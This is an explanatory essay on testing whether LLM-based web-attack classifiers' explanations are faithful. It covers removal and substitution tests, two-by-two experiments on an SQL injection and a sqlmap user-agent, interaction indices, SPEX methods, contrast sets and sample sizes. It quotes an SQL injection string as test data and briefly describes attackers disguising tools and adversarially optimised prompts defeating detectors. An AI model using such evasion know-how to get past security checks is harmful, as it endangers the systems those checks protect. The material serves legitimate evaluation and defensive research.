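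Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that removal tests suit large language models at all. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs, and even deleting a comma can change an answer. Models sometimes refuse unnatural text. They may also keep assigning a positive or negative sentiment after every emotional word has been removed, because they rely on prior knowledge from training. These are strong objections to a conclusion based on one edit and one run, but an experimenter can measure most of the effects. Running the original request several times shows how much the score varies between identical runs. Swapping one browser's name for another, or adding a space, shows how much irrelevant edits change it. Removing the sqlmap header should have a clearly larger effect than either before an experimenter concludes that the header influenced the score.

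For the card's request, an ordinary browser string is probably the best single choice, because it gives the model a familiar kind of input. Substituting one shows how the verdict would differ if the same request appeared to come from a browser. Using several browser strings and at least one blank guards against a result that depends on the particular replacement.

### Removing uncited text for comparison

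A model's score may fall after almost any loss of text, so the standard control removes an equal amount of *uncited* text, chosen at random. If that lowers the score as much as removing the cited evidence does, the explanation has not identified text that affects the score more than the rest of the alert.

DeYoung and colleagues included this comparison when they scored methods that rank the words in a text by importance. In a task that involved checking factual claims against source documents, removing the words ranked highest by LIME, a method that estimates importance from many altered copies of a text, lowered the classifier's probability by 0.212 on average. The drop was 0.037 when the ranking came from the model's attention weights, which govern how much it draws on each word, and 0.034 when the ranking was random. The attention weights therefore did scarcely better than chance, which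 would not have been clear without the random figure.

The control is harder to apply to a single short request. The sample on the card has three uncited fields, two of which have ordinary values that give the model little information. There are only three ways to remove two of the three fields, and none removes text comparable to an SQL fragment. Using longer requests with a full set of headers, or averaging over many requests, would allow a fairer comparison.

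### A test on industrial network traffic

*Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, the study whose detector picks its evidence after reaching its verdict, applied both removal tests to security decisions. The messages being classified use Modbus, a protocol for exchanging measurements and commands between industrial equipment. Software converts each message into six short tokens for its direction, command type, device, length, time since the previous message and any error code. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024, reads these tokens and labels the message "normal" or "critical". The researchers did not train the model further, but gave it a prompt with safety principles and a few examples. It was right about 98% of the time on two public datasets.

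In the separate call where GPT-4o copied out its evidence, it also had to propose a one-token change that would reverse the verdict. The researchers then reran the original classifier on each edited message.

| Edit | Result | All verdicts | Critical | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the cited tokens | Verdict kept | 95.64% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Remove the cited tokens | Verdict flipped | 73.15% | 95.27% | 44.19% |
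| Make the single change that the model proposed | Verdict flipped | 23.43% | Not reported | Not reported |

When GPT-4o had classified a message as critical, removing the tokens it later cited almost always changed the verdict to normal. Removing tokens makes a message look odd, but that doesn't easily explain the change. The model had instructions to treat malformed commands as critical, so any effect of the gaps themselves would more likely have kept the verdict critical.

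Normal verdicts flipped less than half the time, but this does not necessarily mean the explanations were bad. The prompt lists warning signs, and a message is normal if it has none. Removing a routine command or an ordinary time interval does not create a warning sign, so the verdict can stay normal even if the explanation accurately reported what the model had detected. Some of the flips that did occur may have been reactions to the missing command type. The overall flip rate of 73.15% also depends on the mix of cases. The two separate rates imply that about 57% of the tested verdicts were critical. On a working network, where nearly every message is normal, the overall rate would be closer to 44%.

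Other features of the experiment make its results hard to apply to longer alerts. The input had only six tokens, so an explanation that cites three covers half of it and can include the important token without being very selective. The researchers removed the cited tokens together, so the test can't distinguish a token that decided the verdict from one that had no effect. They also reported no random-removal control. Without knowing how many verdicts would flip if three uncited tokens were removed, nobody can say how much of the 95.27% is due to the choice of tokens.

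The model's stated confidence fell by 0.162 on average when the cited tokens were removed. The drop grew with the number of tokens removed, from about 0.084 for one to 0.148 for two and 0.200 for three. This could mean that each cited token contributed something, or only that the model became less confident as the message got shorter. The prompt also didn't specify which label the confidence score, a number between 0 and 1, should refer to, so after a flip the two scores may express confidence in opposite verdicts. The researchers rightly treat the flips as their main evidence.

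A model can point to sensible evidence without knowing what change would reverse its verdict. This may explain why the proposed single changes had a low success rate even though the other results suggest the model could identify the tokens that mattered. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama and Qwen models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences just enough to reverse the labels the models had given them. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. Asking a model to identify the key evidence before editing made the edits look more like human reasoning but lowered the success rate.

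The Modbus study's rules were also stricter because the model could change only one token. A message with two warning signs might stay critical even after the model corrected one of them. The researchers could have measured how often this happened by trying every possible one-token change, since most of the six fields have only a handful of values. If a successful change existed for most messages, the model had failed to find it. Otherwise, the low rate would reflect the classifier's decision rule more than the quality of its explanations.

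### Clinical trials with a random control

Outside security, Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, asked two current models, deepseek-v4-flash and GPT-5.6-terra, to predict from a clinical trial's protocol whether the trial would finish or stop early. Each model gave a probability and quoted up to five passages as evidence. Shen deleted those passages from 250 protocols and asked again. Shen also ran the control that the Modbus experiment lacked, repeating the test with random passages deleted instead, matched in number and similar in total length.

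| Model | Change after deleting cited passages | Change after deleting random passages | Ratio | Same probability without cited passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-flash | 0.152 | 0.110 | 1.4 | 37% of protocols |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0.109 | 0.091 | 1.2 | 14% of protocols |

Deleting the cited evidence changed the model's probability by 0.152 on average, but most of that change also appeared when Shen deleted passages the model had not cited. For 37% of the protocols, deepseek-v4-flash returned exactly the same probability after Shen removed all the evidence it had cited.

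The 37% overstates how often the evidence was irrelevant. The model's written probabilities took only 14 values, all multiples of five percentage points, so a modest shift towards one verdict might not have changed the number. A label probability read from the model's output would have been more sensitive. Shen also counted a change in either direction as an effect, so any random variation between runs would add to both averages and pull the ratio towards 1.

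For comparison, Shen tested a simple statistical predictor whose explanations list the largest terms in its own calculation, so they are faithful except for the smaller terms they leave out. On one task, deleting the passages these explanations cited changed the prediction 2.6 times as much as deleting random passages, a ratio well above those for the language models. But when the task was to estimate how many participants a trial would enrol, all three systems had ratios between 1.8 and 1.9. A favourable result for one kind of alert may therefore not hold for another, even with the same model.

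The ratio of 2.6 also shows that a faithful explanation won't always produce a large number. The predictor responded to concepts such as a tumour's stage, and in 42% of cases a cited concept also appeared elsewhere in the protocol, so deleting the cited passage in those cases left another copy of the same evidence in place.

### When either signal is enough

Duplicate evidence is one form of a more general problem. Suppose a classifier follows the either-one rule, under which an injection or an attack tool's name is enough for a malicious verdict. The verdict stays malicious if the sqlmap header alone is replaced with a browser's name, because the injection is still there, or if the injection alone is replaced with `id=1`, because the header is still there. An experimenter who made only these two edits, one at a time, would wrongly conclude that the classifier used neither signal, although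 each was sufficient.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this mistake to the definition of causation behind such experiments, in which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. In an example he borrows from a philosopher, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by that definition neither of them broke it, which is plainly wrong. Mueller writes mainly about the components of neural networks, but the argument applies equally to the parts of a request.

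One cause can also act as a backup for another. A classifier might use the user-agent header only when it detects no problem in the query. The header then has no effect on the verdict for the original request, but it determines the verdict once the experimenter removes the injection. Mueller notes that researchers have found backup components of this kind inside language models.

He is more cautious about simultaneous causes. When he wrote, nobody had shown fully redundant causes in a large language model. He expected their effects to usually add up, so that removing one cause would make a measurable difference. This is a good reason to record log-odds as well as labels. Still, a model's internal score can level off after one strong sign of attack, so a second sign would add almost nothing, even to the log-odds.

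The remedy is to remove signals together as well as one at a time. Under the either-one rule, the verdict changes only when both the injection and the header are gone. Mueller also recommends adding a signal to an input that lacks it. If adding a sqlmap header to a harmless request changes the verdict to malicious, the classifier can use the header, even if removing it from an attack didn't change the verdict.

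Joint removal requires many more runs as the number of fields grows. Five fields have 31 possible combinations to remove, and 20 headers have more than a million. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a step-by-step search in which the experimenter removes the most influential signal, leaves it out and looks for the next. Grouping related headers would also reduce the number of runs.

The combinations should include signals that the explanation does not cite. In the card's request, the verdict might survive the removal of both the injection and the sqlmap header because `/admin/config.php` is enough by itself. Detecting this requires replacing the URL as well. If the verdict then changed, the injection and the header could still each have been sufficient, and the explanation would be at fault for leaving out the admin page.

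## Changing the payload and the user-agent independently

An experimenter can change the payload and the user-agent independently by making two versions of each and testing all four combinations. Comparing the model's verdicts on these four requests shows what each signal contributes with and without the other. Removing only one signal at a time can miss its effect if the other signal is enough to support the same verdict, and removing both only together cannot separate their contributions.

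For the request on Gachara's card, the query is either `id=1' OR '1'='1` or `id=1`, and the user-agent is either `sqlmap/1.0` or an ordinary browser's string. The method, URL, status code and instructions to the model stay the same. For each of the four combinations, the experimenter reads the model's probability for the label "malicious" and converts it to log-odds, written as L followed by two digits. The first digit is 1 if the query contains the injection, and the second is 1 if the user-agent names sqlmap. For example, L10 is the log-odds for an injection that appears to come from a browser.

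### Effects and interactions

The header has one effect on a harmless query, L01 − L00, and another on an injection, L11 − L10. The *interaction* is the difference between them:

interaction = (L11 − L10) − (L01 − L00) = L11 − L10 − L01 + L00

Calculating the interaction from the payload's two effects gives the same number. If the interaction is zero, naming sqlmap shifts the score by the same amount whatever the query contains. When the other signal is present, each signal adds more if the interaction is positive and less if it is negative.

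A request with both signals can score higher than either request with one even when the signals don't interact, because their separate effects add up. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, show how badly treating a higher combined score as an interaction can mislead audits of language models for bias against people with several marginalised identities. They built 150 artificial datasets that contained no interactions, each with 738 combinations of two identity attributes. This test, combined with a standard check for statistical significance, falsely flagged an average of 66.1 combinations per dataset. Comparing each combination with the sum of its separate effects flagged only 0.09 per dataset.

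### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gives the four requests these scores, which are invented.

| Query | User-agent | Log-odds | Probability of "malicious" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Browser | −4 | 0.018 | Benign |
| Injection | Browser | 3 | 0.953 | Malicious |
| Harmless | sqlmap | 1 | 0.731 | Malicious |
| Injection | sqlmap | 8 | 0.9997 | Malicious |

The injection adds 7 to the log-odds with either header, and the sqlmap header adds 5 with either query. The interaction is 8 − 3 − 1 + (−4) = 0, so this classifier adds its two signals.

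Removing either signal from the request that has both leaves the label unchanged, and removing both changes it to benign. The labels therefore show that either signal is enough, but not that each one still raises the score when the other is present.

Probabilities can also hide part of the header's effect. The sqlmap header raises the probability by 71 percentage points when the query is harmless, but by less than 5 when the query contains an injection, even though it multiplies the odds by about 148 in both cases. The injection alone brings the probability to 0.953, which leaves little room for a further increase. Applying the same interaction formula to the probabilities gives 0.9997 − 0.953 − 0.731 + 0.018, or about −0.67, which looks like strong redundancy.

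Both calculations are correct, but an experimenter who makes both and reports the more interesting one can find an interaction almost at will. The experimenter therefore has to choose the scale before seeing the results. Probabilities or labels suit predictions of how many alerts will reach an analyst, while log-odds are better for finding out how a model combines evidence. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models' unsanctioned behaviour, also measures effects in log-odds.

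Log-odds also seem to suit the way language models respond to prompts. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) varied irrelevant details in prompts, such as the animals in a list, and measured the log-odds between two permitted answers. Their 16 main test models included Qwen-2.5 3B, from the same family as the model on the card. A formula that added up the effects of the details explained about 75% of the variation in the typical experiment. But each detail had only a weak effect, unlike an SQL injection, so the effects of the payload and the header may not add up as neatly.

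Some interactions don't depend on the scale. If naming sqlmap raises the score of a harmless request but lowers the score of an injection, it will do so on the log-odds scale, the probability scale or any other scale that keeps the scores in the same order.

A model's written confidence is a poor substitute for these scores, because rounding can create an interaction. Suppose the classifier in the example writes its confidence in steps of 0.05 and never goes above 0.95 or below 0.05. Its four values might be 0.05, 0.95, 0.75 and 0.95, which give an interaction of about −4 in log-odds, although the true value is zero. Rahul and colleagues had the same problem with questionnaires, where rounding answers to the scale produced more false alarms with every method they tested, including their own.

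### Which results support "further confirming"

According to the explanation on the card, the user-agent further confirms malicious intent. For this explanation to be faithful, the injection must raise the score by itself (L10 clearly above L00), and the user-agent must raise it again when the injection is already there (L11 clearly above L10). The next table adds four more invented sets of scores to the worked example.

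| Pattern | L00 | L10 | L01 | L11 | Header's effect on an injection | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals add up | −4 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Payload only | −4 | 6 | −4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| User-agent only | −4 | −4 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Both required | −4 | −4 | −4 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Either is enough | −4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | −10 |

The card's wording fits only the pattern in which the effects of the payload and the user-agent add together. If the model uses only the payload, the sentence about sqlmap is unfaithful. If it uses only the user-agent, that sentence gives the real cause, but the two sentences about SQL describe text that had no effect on the verdict.

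When the model requires both signals, the explanation is right about which evidence mattered but wrong about how. The query had no effect without the header, so the header was not confirming a conclusion that the query already supported. A faithful explanation would attribute the verdict to the combination. When either signal is enough on its own, the header adds nothing to this particular verdict.

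All four scores are needed to identify the pattern, because the interaction is zero in three of the five rows. Real models will also fall between the rows. A header that adds only 0.1 to the log-odds of an injection may have no more effect than an irrelevant edit, so the experimenter should decide in advance how large an effect must be to count.

### A scanner's name on a harmless request

The harmless query with a sqlmap header is the hardest of the four requests to label, because the right answer depends on what "malicious" covers. If the label describes the request, the verdict should be benign, because `id=1` does nothing to the application. If it describes the sender, the header is evidence that someone is scanning the site. sqlmap normally fetches a page with its original values before altering them, so a harmless request could be the start of an attack. It could also be part of an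 authorised test.

A reasonable detector would let the header raise the score but not decide the verdict. For example, it might give scores of −4 for neither signal, −2 for the header alone, 5 for the injection alone and 7 for both. The header then multiplies the odds by about seven, but the query alone determines the label. An operator could log requests that score −2 without sending each one to an analyst. The classifier in the worked example is worse in this respect, because it would raise an alarm at every harmless request from an authorised sqlmap test.

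A browser's name, on the other hand, should give almost no reassurance. Attackers can disguise their tools, and some use ordinary tools that need no disguise. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a study of how to identify the AI models behind automated attacks, lists the requests that one AI agent sent to a trap server. Every request came from `curl/7.88.1`, an ordinary program for fetching web pages. A detector that relied on the names of attack tools would not have flagged any of them.

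Adding the two signals may not be the best way to use them. Evidence adds up on the log-odds scale only when the pieces are independent, and sqlmap headers and injections tend to appear together. A detector that has already found an injection should probably give the header less weight, which would produce a negative interaction. If testers leave the tool's name in place more often than attackers do, the header could even make an injection less likely to be a real incident.

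The experimenter can test for this kind of judgement by adding a third factor, such as a line in the prompt saying that the company has scheduled a sqlmap test for that day, which brings the number of requests to eight. A model that uses the notice sensibly should be less suspicious of sqlmap traffic when it is present, while its scores for traffic from other tools should hardly change. The model still shouldn't be too trusting, because an attacker who learned of the test could disguise their traffic by putting `sqlmap` in the header. To justify more trust, the notice would have to include something harder to fake, such as the testers' network address.

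### Shapley values and interaction indices

With more than two signals, each one has a different effect for every combination of the others. The *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, combines these effects into one number per signal. Let *v*(*T*) be the model's log-odds when the fields in the set *T* keep their original values and all others have neutral ones. For a request with *n* fields, the Shapley value of field *i* is

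φᵢ = Σ [*v*(*T* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*T*)] / [*n* × C(*n* − 1, *t*)]

The sum covers every set *T* of fields that does not contain *i*. Here *t* is the number of fields in *T*, and C(*n* − 1, *t*) is the number of such sets with *t* fields. The result equals the average change in score when field *i* is restored, if the fields of a fully neutral request are restored one at a time and the average is taken over all possible orders.

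In the worked example, the payload's Shapley value is 7 and the user-agent's is 5. They add up to 12, the difference between the request with both signals and the request with neither. Shapley values always add up to this difference, which is one reason they are popular.

Shapley values can also hide the decision rule that the experiment is meant to reveal. In the "both required" pattern, each signal adds 0 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second. In the "either is enough" pattern, these contributions are reversed. Each signal's Shapley value is the average of the two, so it is 5 in both patterns.

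An *interaction index* separates them. For a pair of fields *i* and *j*, it takes a weighted average of this quantity over all the sets *T* that contain neither field:

*v*(*T* ∪ {*i*, *j*}) − *v*(*T* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*T* ∪ {*j*}) + *v*(*T*)

This is the interaction formula from the two-by-two experiment, applied in every possible context. With only two fields there is one context, and the index is 10 for "both required" and −10 for "either is enough". *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives the general definition, which extends to groups of three or more.

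An exact calculation requires scoring all 2ⁿ combinations, which is feasible for the five fields on Gachara's card but rarely for 20 headers.

Random combinations are enough if the experimenter wants only each factor's separate effect. Järviniemi and colleagues studied 12 features of a scenario, some with up to eight versions, which makes more than seven million combinations. They drew each feature independently at random, collected over 600,000 responses from 23 models in 11 scenarios, and fitted a formula that adds up the features' effects on the log-odds. The formula has no interaction terms, so it would not distinguish a model that requires two signals together from one that adds their effects.

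### How SPEX and ProxySPEX find interactions

Two methods from 2025 search for interactions without running every combination. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) relies on the observation that only a few interactions have much influence on a language model's output, and that these usually involve few features. A feature can be a word, a sentence or a field.

SPEX writes the model's score as a sum with one term for every possible set of features, which mathematicians call a Fourier transform. For two signals, let *x*₁ and *x*₂ each be 1 if the signal is present and −1 if it is absent. The sum is then

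L = *c*₀ + *c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + *c*₁₂*x*₁*x*₂

and *c*₁₂ is a quarter of the interaction. A text of 1,000 words has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such terms, nearly all of them negligible. SPEX finds the large ones in three steps:

1. It hides features in carefully chosen patterns, so that the results can be combined into totals that each contain many terms. If only one term in a total is large, the total is almost equal to that term.
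2. It repeats the measurements with shifted patterns. Each shift keeps or reverses the sign of a term, depending on which features the term involves, so the sequence of signs identifies those features. The shifts come from an error-correcting code of the kind that recovers garbled messages, which lets SPEX tolerate some noise.
3. It accounts for the terms it has found, which can expose others in the remaining totals, and continues until it finds no more.

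Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two sets of reading questions. Its formula was up to 20% better than methods that give each feature a single score at predicting how a model would respond when new combinations of text were hidden. In one 128-sentence input, the most important three-way interaction SPEX found was between exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. An alert assembled from many log lines poses a similar problem.

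SPEX was also applied to an error by GPT-4o mini. In the usual trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley away from five people. In this version, the trolley was already heading away from the people, so there was no reason to pull the lever, but the model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction between both occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. The model was apparently responding to the familiar puzzle as a whole, which a single-word score could not show.

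SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to analyse an input with 100 features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that large interactions are usually hierarchical, meaning that if three features have an important joint effect, pairs of them tend to have one too. In 20 examples from each of two tasks, over 80% of the relevant smaller sets were also among the most important terms.

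ProxySPEX hides features at random, records the model's scores and trains a substitute on them. The substitute is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, which builds its prediction from many small sequences of yes-or-no questions. Trees learn hierarchical patterns well, and a program can calculate their interactions directly. About 200 terms were enough to reproduce the substitute's accuracy. ProxySPEX predicted the language models' outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than LASSO, which scores each feature separately.

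In its largest tests, ProxySPEX used 8*n* log₂ *n* runs for *n* features. For 20 headers, that would be about 690 prompts instead of a million. This figure is only a guide, because Butler and colleagues tested inputs with at least 60 features. ProxySPEX works less well when an interaction is not hierarchical. It can handle a "both required" rule, because each signal still matters on average. It would have more trouble with a header that raises the score of harmless requests by exactly as much as it lowers the score of injections, because the header's average effect is zero.

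Thies and colleagues have since improved on this approach with ProxySHAP, which calculates interactions from the trees much faster and can then correct for differences between the trees and the real model. It had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. They recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, which would include most web requests if each header counts as one feature.

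SPEX and ProxySPEX hid features by replacing them with a mask token. An auditor testing a classifier like Gachara's would do better to replace them with the neutral values from the two-by-two experiment.

### How many requests to test

Four scores from one base request describe the model's behaviour only on that request. The header might affect the score for SQL injection but not for script attacks, or for obscure payloads but not for famous ones. A general claim about the model requires many base requests of each attack type, each tested in all four versions.

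The experimenter should choose the base requests before seeing the results. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that if researchers keep adjusting a scenario until a model misbehaves and then remove one feature, the misbehaviour will probably decrease whatever the feature was, because the researchers started from an unusually bad result. Similarly, base requests selected because the user-agent header seemed important will exaggerate its importance.

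Each base request serves as its own control. Some requests look far more suspicious than others, and subtracting one version's score from another's removes most of that variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the statistics for comparing two models on the same questions, and they apply equally to two versions of the same requests. If the two sets of scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the average difference. (Miller's worked example gives a third, but his formula gives a half.) Scores for two copies of a request that differ only in one header should correlate more strongly than that, so pairing would reduce the variance further.

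Miller's formula for the number of base requests, when the scores come from token probabilities, is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × ω²/δ²

Here δ is the smallest average effect worth detecting, and ω is the standard deviation of the effect across requests. For the usual 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, *z*₁ is 1.96 and *z*₂ is 0.84. If the header's effect on injections has a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale in a small pilot, and the experimenter wants to detect an average effect of 0.5, which multiplies the odds by 1.65, the test needs 2.8² × 4/0.25, or 126, base requests. Measuring the interaction to the same precision could take about twice as many, because it involves four scores instead of two.

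The 126 requests must be independent, but requests made from the same template are correlated. If a script produces ten injections by changing the parameter's name, the model will probably treat them alike, so the ten will provide little more information than one. With ten requests per template and a correlation of 0.5 between their effects, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, to 693 requests from about 70 templates. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error three times as large.

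A simple way to allow for them is to resample whole templates at random, recalculate the average each time and see how much it varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, because different wordings of one question are not independent. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library for paired and grouped comparisons of this kind.

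The average effect should not be the only result reported, because it can hide large effects in opposite directions. *SameFact* (2026) reports a two-by-two experiment, with two framings and two sets of options, on how sensitive six language models' first actions were to safety information. For the Mistral model, changing the set of options raised the sensitivity by 9.7 percentage points under one framing and lowered it by 18.3 points under the other. The average effect was −4.3 points, while the interaction, which is the difference between the two effects, was 28.0 points (95% interval 22.8 to 33.4).

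### When only labels are available

*McNemar's test* is the standard way to compare labels for matched requests when a service returns no probabilities. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) uses it to test whether a cue in the prompt changes a model's refusals. The test uses only the requests whose labels change and measures whether those changes lean in one direction. Suppose that adding a sqlmap header to 300 injections turns 12 benign verdicts malicious and 3 malicious verdicts benign. If the header had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time.

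This is reasonable evidence that the header matters, but the other 285 injections contribute nothing to the test. If every request behaved like the worked example, the header would add 5 to the log-odds of each injection without changing any labels, and the test would detect no effect.

The header can also change the labels of harmless requests, but those changes should not be added to the same count, because the two comparisons share a base request and so are not independent. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) translated different parts of harmful prompts, which raised the same problem, and it resampled whole test cases instead of pooling the changes. Testing each attack type separately increases the chance that at least one result is a fluke, so both studies use the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.

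Repeated runs can partly replace missing probabilities. In an example by Miller, where the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Reading the token probabilities achieves the full reduction in one run if the model answers immediately. If it writes out its reasoning first, the probabilities depend on that reasoning, so repeats are still needed. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make the answers more consistent, because this changes the behaviour under study. At the card's low temperature, repeats would add little.

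### Several prompt wordings

Averaging over several prompts or judging models is the only way to reduce the error that comes from using just one, however many requests are sent. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ignoring choices such as the prompt and the judging model made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications. Messing recommends a small pilot that combines every prompt with every other condition, to find out which choices matter before running the full experiment.

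Prompt wording sometimes matters little. In Messing's safety example, it accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance by itself, and most of the rest came from differences between judging models. But *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave language-model judges two equivalent sets of instructions for ten questions, and switching between the sets reversed the majority verdict on several questions. In phishing detection, *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports failure rates above 97% under instructions optimised to cause failures. Wording can also affect how attributes interact. When Rahul and colleagues reworded their prompt, the same combinations of attributes still interacted, but the direction of the interaction could change.

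The number of prompt wordings to test depends on the claim. Gachara's classifier was trained on one fixed format and receives requests in that format, so an auditor studying how it behaves in use can keep the prompt constant. For a general-purpose model that companies will instruct differently, the auditor should run all four versions of every request under several prompts. If the header confirms the verdict under one prompt and has no effect under another, the result applies to the model with particular instructions.

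## Separating the meaning of a signal from its wording

Changing the payload and the user-agent independently shows which of them affects the verdict, but not whether the model responds to a signal's meaning or only to its wording. Two further edits can test this. One makes the request harmless but keeps the suspicious wording, and the other rewords the attack without changing what it does.

### Two complementary edits

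Harmless requests can contain suspicious strings. Someone who searches an online bookshop for a sqlmap tutorial sends the tool's name in the request, and a customer named O'Brien sends the same quotation mark that the injection on Gachara's card depends on. An attacker can also get the same result with differently worded payloads, because SQL allows many ways of writing the same condition and the web allows several encodings of the same character.

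The table compares a matcher, which flags any request containing "sqlmap" or a quotation mark, with an ideal reader, which works out what each request would do.

| Request | Wording | Behaviour | String matcher | Reader of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection from the card | Suspicious | Attack | Malicious | Malicious |
| Search for a sqlmap tutorial | Suspicious | Harmless | Malicious | Benign |
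| Surname O'Brien in an order form | Suspicious | Harmless | Malicious | Benign |
| Equivalent injection with neither string | Unfamiliar | Attack | Benign | Malicious |
| Record number 1 | Ordinary | Harmless | Benign | Benign |

The experimenter needs both edits because a model could pass either test alone by giving every request the same verdict. Calling every request malicious would catch all the rewritten attacks, while calling every request benign would avoid false alarms on tutorial searches.

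Real models usually fall somewhere between the two columns, so it helps to measure the effects of wording and behaviour on the log-odds separately. Suppose a classifier scores 6 for the injection on the card, 2 for a harmless request with the same suspicious wording, 1 for the rewritten injection and −4 for an ordinary request. Making the request an attack adds 4 or 5 to the score, depending on the wording. Suspicious wording adds 5 or 6, depending on the behaviour. This classifier responds to the attack itself, but slightly more to the wording, and it wrongly labels the harmless request with suspicious wording as malicious.

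### Contrast sets

The paired method comes from research on language tests. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small changes to existing test items, usually ones that changed the right answer. One item pairs two photographs with a caption saying that two chow dogs face each other in one of them. The caption is true, but replacing "Two" with "Three" makes it false. A model that relies on some accidental feature of the caption will tend to give the same answer to both versions.

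Such accidental features are common. In one widely used dataset, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in examples where the answer is yes. A model can score well by treating those words as a sign that the answer is no. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, and the models they tested did up to 25% worse on them than on the original items.

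They also defined a strict measure, *contrast consistency*, in which a model gets credit for a set only if it is right about every item. In a collection of attack-and-harmless pairs, a classifier that calls everything malicious gets half the items right but no complete pair.

Contrast sets differ from *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered to change a model's answer while the right answer stays the same. Rewriting an attack while preserving its behaviour also leaves the right answer unchanged. However, if an experimenter keeps only the rewrites that fool a particular model, the results show that the model has weaknesses but not how often ordinary changes of wording affect it. Gardner and colleagues recommend writing the edits without looking at a model's answers, except in a few early trials to find which features are worth testing. About a week of one person's work produced roughly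 1,000 items for many of the datasets.

Contrast sets can show that a model's decision rule is wrong, but a good score can't confirm that the rule is right, because nobody can write every relevant variation. For example, a string matcher with a long enough list would pass any fixed set of rewrites.

### Checking that an edit works as intended

Every edit rests on a claim about behaviour that can be wrong. If an application puts a surname between quotation marks without escaping it, the apostrophe in O'Brien ends the string early and the database reports a syntax error. The request has an effect, even though the customer has done nothing malicious and sees no one else's data. A student who searches for the exact text `' OR '1'='1` to find out what it means is also innocent, but on a vulnerable search page the text would add a condition to the SQL command. An SQL parser, a program that works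 out the structure of a command, would reveal both problems. The experimenter then has to decide whether "malicious" refers to the sender's purpose or the request's effect, and state how the application handles its input.

Running the edited input is a stronger check. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models*, used two language models to write disguised versions of 100 web attacks and submitted them to deliberately vulnerable test applications. Only 80 of the 100 were functionally equivalent to the originals. If a rewrite breaks an attack, a benign verdict may be correct, but an experimenter who skipped this check would count that verdict as a failure.

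Published tools for rewriting code have similar faults. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) reused earlier studies' implementations of transformations that were supposed to preserve a program's behaviour. The researchers checked up to 20 transformed functions by hand and excluded 23 transformations as incorrect. They acknowledge that more faults may remain.

An edit can preserve behaviour and still change something else that the model responds to. In *Mitigating fix reversal*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) added wordless comments to a vulnerable function, which made it longer without changing what it did. CodeBERT, an older and much smaller code model, then gave the function a higher probability of being vulnerable, high enough in one case to raise an alarm. Rewriting a web payload often makes it longer or odder too, so the experimenter should apply the same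 kind of rewrite to harmless requests. If the harmless requests' scores rise as much as the attack's score, the model is probably reacting to the rewrite.

Rewrites should also resemble input the model could plausibly encounter. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) tested 11 kinds of edit to code, including renaming, adding statements that never run and reordering unrelated statements. The researchers used a statistical measure of predictability to confirm that their edits had not made the code less natural.

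### Explanations of rewritten code

Lu and colleagues compared models' explanations of software vulnerabilities with the known causes and also tested whether the explanations survived rewriting. The ten models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-3.5, Grok 4, QwQ-32B and three small Llama and Qwen models. On real vulnerabilities, 30.3% of correct verdicts (725 of 2,394) came with the wrong root cause. The share was 34.6% when the prompt contained only the code and 26.1% when it also named the type of weakness to look for. Those explanations were wrong but may still have been faithful, because a model may really have flagged a function because of the harmless line it cited.

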